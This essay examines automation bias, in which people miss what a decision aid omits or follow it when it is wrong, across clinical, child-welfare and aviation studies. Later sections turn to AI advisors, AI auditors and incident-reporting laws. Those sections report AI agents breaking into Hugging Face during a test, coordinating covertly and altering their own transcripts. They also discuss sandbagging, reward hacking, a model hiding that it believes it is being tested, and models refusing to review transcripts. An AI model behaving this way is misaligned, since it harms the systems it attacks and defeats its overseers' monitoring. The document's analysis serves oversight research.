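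These misses make it difficult to blame the separate screens alone, but they don't rule out the software as a cause, because a fever and a high score fit many illnesses and only the trip pointed to Ebola. Meier said he would have called the CDC if he had known Duncan had come from Liberia, though he would still have thought Ebola unlikely because Duncan denied contact with anyone sick. One would expect a doctor in his position to say this afterwards. The hospital also told Congress that Meier had repeatedly opened parts of the record containing the travel entry, though it did not know what he had read there.

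Training was probably as important as the screens. Varga (2014), in *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga*, told Congress that the hospital had received a CDC warning in July to consider Ebola in feverish patients from the affected countries. On 1 August, managers were told by email that the record already included a travel question for every patient. This would have done more to ensure that nurses asked the question than that doctors read the answer. The panel found that the emergency department had not finished its Ebola training and was busy launching a trauma programme and shortening its intake process.

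The layout probably made the miss much more likely, but not inevitable. A doctor alert to Ebola could have asked about travel, and a nurse alert to it would have told the doctor about the trip. Showing the trip on the doctor's first screen would have been an easy way to protect the patient when neither did.

Within days, the hospital moved the travel history to a part of the record that nurses and doctors shared, and staff began asking about travel as soon as a patient arrived. If the answers suggested Ebola, the software showed a pop-up alert with instructions. Nobody can tell from Dallas how much the new screens helped, because the hospital also retrained its staff face to face at the start of every shift, and by then everyone there had heard of Ebola.

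Meier told the newspaper that travel history is rarely medically significant, according to the Dallas Observer's *Presby Would Like the Media to Please Stop Rehashing Its Ebola Crisis*. He was probably right about most of his patients, and it would make sense to leave travel history off a screen designed for them. The revised form has a similar weakness. It refers to the regions of Africa where Ebola was spreading, so a patient with a new virus from somewhere else might not set off the alert.

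## Automation bias: what people miss when a decision aid is silent

Once the Dallas hospital had a pop-up alert for Ebola, a doctor who saw no alert could easily stop thinking about a patient's travels, which would be a mistake if the patient had caught a new virus outside Africa. Psychologists call this error automation bias, which means giving a decision aid's output, or its silence, more weight than the evidence warrants.

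*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking, or despite contradictory information. The doctor who overlooks the new virus makes an omission error. Staff would make a commission error if the software showed an Ebola alert for a man just back from Dublin and they isolated him without asking where he had been.

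Omission errors matter more for a data schema, because software cannot flag events it has no category for. The absence of an alert can still be informative about other events. Suppose an aid monitors 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are seriously ill. Eighty of the 100 have illnesses the aid can recognise, and it flags 76 of them, along with 924 patients who are not seriously ill. The other 20 have an illness it has no category for.

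| | All 10,000 patients | The 9,000 without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses the aid can recognise | 80 (0.80%) | 4 (0.04%) |
| Illness with no category | 20 (0.20%) | 20 (0.22%) |

A doctor who sees no flag can worry much less about the familiar illnesses. But the risk of the new illness hasn't fallen, and that illness now accounts for 20 of the 24 remaining cases.

### Six silent events in a simulated cockpit

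*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight, half with an imperfect automated aid and half without. The students used a joystick to follow a moving circle on a screen, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. The aid announced these events and told students what to do.

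Each student saw 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Silent events noticed, out of 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
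| Wrong instructions avoided, out of 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 (they received none) |
| Total out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the silent events, compared with 97% for those without it. Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the first group, but only 59% fits the report's averages. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid did better. Skitka and colleagues write in the published abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the silent events but not overall.

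The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, perhaps because the joystick needed constant attention and checking the gauges diverted some of it. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have agreed to explain their mistakes.

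The experiment rules out bad data and office rules as explanations, because accurate gauges were on the same screen. It is weaker evidence about working pilots, because the participants were students earning course credit and a gauge they missed simply returned to normal after ten seconds. But Skitka mentions a companion study in which pairs of pilots in a simulator also showed automation bias.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they must verify the aid's instructions, and others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of this significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Training about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, in which students followed wrong instructions, from 3.84 to 2.59.

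The "Verify" prompt was unlikely to help with silent events because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. People who receive an instruction know when and what to check, but to catch a silent event they have to watch the gauges constantly.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Breast screening has used similar aids for decades. The R2 ImageChecker marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and its users were supposed to study the film as usual before looking at the marks. In a British trial with 50 readers, the marks made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests. But the computer missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial.

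In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the computer had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the computer's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

| Correct decisions | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
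| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. After excluding six of them, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the computer and 54% without it.

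The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with the computer recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers and nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, about 16 points remain unexplained. Patient Care reports a smaller effect in another study, where radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers when working alone and 30.1% when using the computer.

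Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the missing marks could have misled readers in two ways. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less carefully. Or they may have seen something ambiguous, noticed that the computer had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. The second response would be understandable, because the software put about two marks on the average case, so a film with none was unusual and seemed to mean something.

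In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the same ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and reread them six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median detection fell from 71% to 39%.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on these cancers with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Readers' searching changed little while detection fell sharply, so some readers probably looked at a cancer and dismissed it. Part of the fall may reflect a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, because readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked.

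### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied commission errors by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard way to classify mammogram findings. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

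| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, although five people are too few for a precise estimate. The table compares results for right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms without any suggestion.

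Comparing diagnoses made with and without an aid can change the conclusion about how much people defer to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) is a randomised trial of AI for diagnosing lung samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of these the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the diagnosis made without AI had also been wrong, so only 12 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong. Without that comparison, the 93 shared errors would suggest heavy deference.

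In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (swollen arteries) in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

Taib's readers were also experienced, so experience may protect people better against a wrong suggestion than against silence. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, drawing a similar contrast. An expert can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless feature, but if the AI marks nothing, the expert first has to decide to keep looking.

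### More cancers found overall

AI support has nevertheless improved breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI support, AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

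Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Fewer cancers were also diagnosed between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

These results are compatible with large losses on cancers that the AI misses. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and raises detection of those from 75% to 85%. For the other ten, detection falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's study.

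| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers the AI marks | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| 10 cancers the AI misses | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| All 100 | 74.6 | 80.4 |

The screening programme finds about six more cancers overall, but it now misses three that radiologists would have found alone. If one type of tumour is hard for the AI to recognise, most of these missed cancers will be in women with that type, and the average won't show this.

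Where radiologists look may explain both the gain and the loss from AI support. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Looking less at the rest is efficient, but it could lead them to miss a cancer there.

### Wrong risk scores on a child-protection hotline

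Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a faulty aid than the readers in these experiments. These workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that predicted whether the county would later place each child outside the home and whether someone would call about the child again. The software displayed the highest of these predictions as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

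Some scores were wrong because a glitch turned certain facts about a family into zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the software should have displayed between August 2016 and December 2017. They could then compare cases with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. Workers who simply followed the display would have investigated these cases at the same rate.

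| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The workers' extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11–15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose risk the software had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

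They did this while taking the software into account. Before its launch, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of calls the county investigated hardly changed, so the workers were choosing different cases.

Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had reported and could open county records on the family's demographics, criminal history and past contact with child welfare. These records still held the correct facts where the software had used zeros. The workers had also made such decisions before the score existed, so they were used to reading the records.

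This could work without anyone noticing the glitch, because a worker who heard an alarming account and saw a long history in the records would have sent an investigator whatever the score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the software had summarised the underlying facts beside the score, workers might have spotted the error, or might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

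The evidence has some weaknesses. A "correct" score was only what the model should have predicted, and most displayed scores were close to it. The recalculation could also include changes made after the call that the worker could not have known about, such as a different person being named as the suspected abuser. Workers also corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates, except among the highest scores.

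Even so, this is good evidence that people can overrule a wrong score in real work. It is weaker evidence that they can make up for gaps in a schema, because the glitch damaged the score but left the facts intact elsewhere. If the county's records had no place for a fact, only the caller could have supplied it.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of this. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use their usual resources and read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted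 the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given sound advice for all six patients scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice for three of the six scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the flawed advice had no effect on scores for the other three patients, it lowered scores by about 28 points for the three it concerned.

All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output. The course clearly did not make them immune to automation bias. It may still have helped, but there is no way to tell from this trial because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

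Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 skin specialists and trainees from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After giving each answer, participants saw a language model's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

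| | Physician judged that a source supported the model | Physician judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Committing to an answer first did not protect physicians well when a source seemed to support the model's mistake. But the numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign convincing sources. Some physicians may have been unsure of their first answer and therefore more willing both to believe the source and to switch.

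The physicians also failed to adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right. A warning that made them more sceptical might have led them to keep some of the right answers they abandoned, but it could have prevented a larger number of corrections.

Less evidence comes from ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes written by those who didn't, and found no detectable difference. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would notice a symptom that the chatbot left out. The experiments with doctors and language models also provide more evidence about commission errors than omission errors, because the model usually gave a definite answer that a doctor could look up.

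### Remedies that researchers have tested

Looking at the evidence before the aid's output is one of the more promising remedies, despite Chanda's result. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, some participants saw a mammogram and the computer's marks together. Others searched the image first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. Searching first led to fewer missed cancers overall and no more false alarms. When the computer was right, however, people who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start.

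The order may matter less when doctors diagnose patients with a language model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

Explanations have done less well. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. Like the sources in Chanda's study, explanations help only if people can tell good ones from bad ones.

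RSNA's list of possible safeguards includes showing the AI's confidence, but Dratsch's experiment did not test this. A confidence figure would also help little with an illness the AI has no category for, because the AI might be highly confident about everything it can recognise. The AI could instead be made to mark more areas so that it misses fewer cancers, but the extra marks take time to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

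### When people correct an aid

People need independent information to catch an aid's omissions, but the students with accurate gauges show that having it isn't enough. The Allegheny workers had to deal with the caller's account as part of their job, while the students could go for long periods without looking at the gauges and without anything seeming to go wrong. An institution that wants people to catch omissions should therefore make the other source part of their ordinary work, for example by having a doctor ask about travel before opening the summary.

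People also need time to use that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on decision aids. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. If a hospital uses AI to shorten each reading, readers may lose the time they need to find what the AI missed.

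Expertise helps most when people learned to do the work without the aid. The Allegheny workers did, but people who start after such software arrives may not. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this as an open question, which they cannot answer with their data.

Responsibility also seems to matter, but adding a second person does not reliably increase it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students missed about as many silent events as students working alone, perhaps because each could leave the watching to the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made fewer such errors when they had to justify their decisions. This probably works better if people must explain how they checked, because a radiologist held accountable only for missed cancers may start recalling every patient for more tests.

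Without feedback, even careful people may not realise that an aid has got worse. The computer missed about a third of the cancers in the original British trial and two-thirds in Alberdi's follow-up. Ten of the 20 readers who used it in the follow-up returned a questionnaire. Of those ten, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful.

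Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises radiologists to write a line whenever they and the AI disagree, so that after a year they know where the AI tends to fail in their own department. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the log will omit any cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The Swedish researchers found such cancers by following the women for two years after screening.

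## AI advisors and the people who rely on them for oversight

The aids in those experiments marked an image or proposed an answer, and their users could usually look at the same evidence. An AI advisor searches, summarises or recommends for someone who decides or oversees. That person often reads only the summary, so they are unlikely to notice anything in a record the advisor never opened.

### One question and 1,000 reports

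The safety director of a fictional hospital group asks an AI advisor, "What were our main safety problems last month?" A language model reads the question and short descriptions of its tools, which can search incident reports, staff rotas or patients' letters. It picks a tool and writes a query using the entity types and fields that the tool accepts. The database finds the matching records, and the software ranks them and passes only the first 50 to the model, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and processing that text costs money. The model then writes a summary of those 50 records.

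Access rules also affect what an AI advisor reports. In Palantir's system, an AI agent gets its permissions from a human user or a project. An advisor working for a ward manager may therefore search fewer records than one working for the director, though their summaries could look equally complete.

Staff and patients wrote 1,000 reports that month. Forty were about a new telephone system that cut off people who rang for advice after going home. Ten of these were letters from patients, which the group keeps in a separate system. Nurses wrote the other 30 on an incident form with categories for falls, medication, infection, equipment and "other". They filed 16 under "other", eight under equipment, and six under medication because the callers had wanted to ask about tablets.

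| Stage | All reports | About falls | About the telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written during the month | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| In the system the model searched | 850 | 190 | 30 |
| In the named categories it asked for | 700 | 190 | 14 |
| Among the 50 passed to the model | 50 | 14 | 1 |
| In the summary | Five main problems | First on the list | Not mentioned |

Choosing the incident tool excluded the ten letters, and asking only for named categories excluded another 16 reports. The ranking treated reports about falls and telephones equally, but its selection of 50 had room for only one telephone report. A model asked for the main problems will reasonably leave out one that appears in only one report, so the summary may omit the telephone problem even if every sentence in it is true.

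Giving the model all 700 reports would have helped less than one might expect, because the telephone reports would still have been split between two categories, each labeled as something else.

Before the group had an advisor, the director might have looked at a bar chart of the five categories. It would not have mentioned telephones either, but it would have shown 150 reports under "other", and a director who remembered a lower figure from the month before might have asked what they were. The summary removes this hint. The main argument that AI advisors make a schema's gaps worse is that the database has already limited what people can find, and the advisor then makes a second selection that is harder to see.

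### Letting the model read everything

The same model could also have found the problem. Given all 1,000 reports, it could have identified "rang off", "line went dead" and "couldn't get through to the ward" as the same problem and suggested a new category for callers who were cut off. It could also match different spellings of a name without the long list of variants that American statisticians needed for drugs. Used this way, a language model makes the schema less restrictive, because nobody has to predict the problem in advance.

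The model would still make mistakes. If it recognised 36 of the 40 telephone reports and wrongly added ten of the other 960, its new category would hold 46 reports, 78% of them correct. The director would see a count of 46 reports instead of 40, which is better than not being told about the problem at all.

In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that groups conversations without preset labels. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a later OpenAI system that finds ChatGPT's mistakes without a preset list of faults. Language models acting as judges search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. They group the faults they find and summarise each group.

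The judges found some faults that would be hard to list beforehand. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells. The mistake became apparent only after the user ran the macro and complained.

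Sheahan reports two checks on the method. The groups of faults reproduced known differences between three OpenAI models, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone compared with GPT-4o's. This shows that the judges respond to something real, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems they miss. Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts on a test set of good and bad conversations, using the F1 score, which combines missed problems and false alarms:

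F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all real problems)

The telephone category would score 2 × 36 / (46 + 40), or 0.84. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 scored higher than the older o3, which scored higher than o1, so this kind of search is improving as models improve. But the experts decided what counted as a real problem, so the judges could not lose points for missing something the experts did not recognise either.

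Even this search is selective, because it starts from users whose mood worsens. Sheahan found that their conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. If these conversations made up 10% of the total (an invented figure), they would contain only about 18% of the violations. Most of the rest would be in conversations with users who stayed content, perhaps because they believed a wrong answer.

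The search is also less likely to find harm to people outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The judges found the conversation because the user became anxious, and the girl's feelings were not in the data. If the user had been pleased, the search would probably have missed the conversation.

### What happened when investigators delegated their reading

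In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

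The investigators could not have read the evidence themselves. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments on the message board. A million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators instead spent about $400,000 on AI analysis and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to let them process more text per minute.

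METR warned that its AI analysts might have made errors that nobody caught, and that their biases had probably influenced the investigators' impressions. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically. This could do more damage than leaving out a fact. For example, if an agent breaking into a server wrote that it was "checking the server's configuration", a summary that repeated the phrase would accurately report what the agent wrote but might hide the break-in.

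METR's warning is a careful team's judgment of its own work, so it does not show how much the summaries changed anyone's conclusions. Doctors made worse diagnoses after reading flawed recommendations, which suggests that the effect could be large. But the doctors had only a few short cases and could look things up, while the investigators could check only a small part of what their AI analysts had read.

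Hall and Thompson measured how well AI auditors recognise misbehaviour in transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms set at 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, and about 80% of the cases of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Auditors might do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour, because the test covered kinds that people had already named, and most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to do it.

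The false alarms become a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 100 | 80 |
| Innocent | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 14% of the flags are correct, and someone still has to examine 575 very long transcripts. If only ten transcripts contained sandbagging, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

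Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are not suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for known error rates. If f is the share of transcripts flagged, e the false alarm rate and s the share of real cases caught, the true share p is:

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. But if the true false alarm rate were 4.5%, the same number of flags would mean that about 1.7% of transcripts contained sandbagging. The method therefore works well for common misbehaviour, but for rare misbehaviour it needs a very accurate estimate of the false alarm rate.

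Hall and Thompson wanted to test two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to review the transcripts. This was inconvenient, but the researchers at least knew they had no answer from either model.

### Which AI incidents developers must report

Government officials who oversee AI developers depend partly on what the developers tell them, and a legal definition of what developers must report can work much like an entity type. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their most powerful models, and both use the same four-part definition of these incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both also define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage,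 in a single incident of certain kinds.

| Developers must report | An event outside this part of the definition |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changing or removing them, if this causes death or bodily injury | Thieves copy the weights, and nobody comes to harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A model's cyberattack costs a company $300 million |
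| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | A model runs for a week against its developer's instructions without injuring anyone |
| A model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | An engineer's mistake leaves the monitoring switched off for a month |

The theft of the weights and the month without monitoring would be important warnings, but a developer could reasonably conclude that these definitions do not require it to report either. An earlier National Law Review summary of the RAISE Act, which seems to describe the law before its final amendment, lists the theft of weights and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls".

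The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the definition can be to apply. It happened during a test of hacking skill rather than deception. The agents also altered some of their own transcripts. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York's gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so an incident with a model kept entirely in California could be reportable only there.

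Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the amendment may make it easier for developers to comply with both laws. That is an advantage, and a narrow definition also keeps trivial reports from burying serious ones. But when two states use the same definition, the second is less likely to learn of something the first state's law leaves out. Similarly, in the Belgrade reviews, several offices checked a target against the same faulty records.

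Both states let members of the public report incidents, but a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Neither law provides a category for worrying events that don't qualify. Large developers must also send both states summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which may include some of these events.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of an incident. New York's oversight office has more freedom because it can recommend any change to the state's law in its annual reports. Those reports start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

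Companies can choose to disclose more. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. These reports give outsiders information that the laws may not require companies to disclose, but OpenAI decides what to include.

### Which activity AI developers monitor

A developer can't report what its own staff never saw. OpenAI wrote after the July attack that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the system was not running at the time. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the gap in coverage mattered more than the quality of the monitor.

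OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company now monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, come first, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these find.

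The protection that four layers of oversight give depends on how they are arranged. If they work in sequence and each passes on 90% of the real problems it receives, only about 66% reach a person (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each layer instead checks everything, catches 90% of problems independently of the others and can raise an alarm alone, all four miss only one problem in 10,000. The second figure is too optimistic for any real system, because layers that look for the same kinds of misbehaviour tend to miss the same problems.

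OpenAI seems aware that looking for known problems is not enough. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates tests for known risks from monitoring during training and use, and from audits in which people or models search for faults. Monitoring real activity at least gives reviewers a chance of seeing problems nobody thought to test for.

Most investigators still rely on what a model writes. METR found that the agents had made small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and it could not rule out having missed more skillful ones. It also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry argues that the investigators therefore relied mostly on the system's description of itself, and that the published reports show no sign that anyone examined the model's internal activity.

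Written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's researchers worry that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

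One response is to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the recovered numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

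This method can reveal things that a transcript does not record. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used it to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Someone who read only the transcripts could have mistaken good behaviour in a test for evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

But the training rewards descriptions that help to recover the numbers, and doesn't directly reward clarity or accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also produce much more text, which overseers may again ask an AI advisor to summarise.

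### Safeguards and what they cost

The hospital example gives a rough idea of how well some safeguards would work.

| Safeguard | Telephone reports it would bring to the director's attention | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read 50 reports chosen at random | 2 on average | 50 reports |
| Read everything under "other" | 16 | 150 reports |
| Read all the patients' letters | 10 | 150 letters |
| Ask another advisor to search the same categories | Probably none | One summary |

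Reading raw records at random is the only one of these methods that does not depend on how anyone has filed them. In an afternoon, the director can read 50 reports, which gives about an 88% chance of seeing at least one about the telephones and a 61% chance of seeing two or more, when a pattern might start to show. If only four of the 1,000 reports were about telephones, the chance of seeing even one would fall to about 19%. Random reading also suits short reports much better than agents' transcripts, since a single transcript can take more than a week of work to read.

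Reviewing the "other" category is more efficient here, because telephone reports make up 11% of that category but only 4% of all reports. The best evidence for this kind of review is the text search that separated fentanyl from tramadol in American death records. But reviewing "other" would miss the 14 telephone reports that nurses filed under equipment or medication. If managers press staff to use "other" less, staff may also file more reports under the wrong named category, where the review would miss them.

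An institution could also keep a log of questions that its advisor can't answer. If the director asks how many callers the telephones cut off, the advisor should reply that the incident form has no field for this, and save the question for whoever maintains the form. In Los Angeles, it became obvious that a police list had no field for ethnicity when residents asked about the list's ethnic make-up. Such a log would take little effort to keep, but it is useful only if the advisor reports that it has no answer. If the advisor counts equipment faults instead, the director will get a plausible number and the question won't be logged. The log also can't record questions that nobody thinks to ask.

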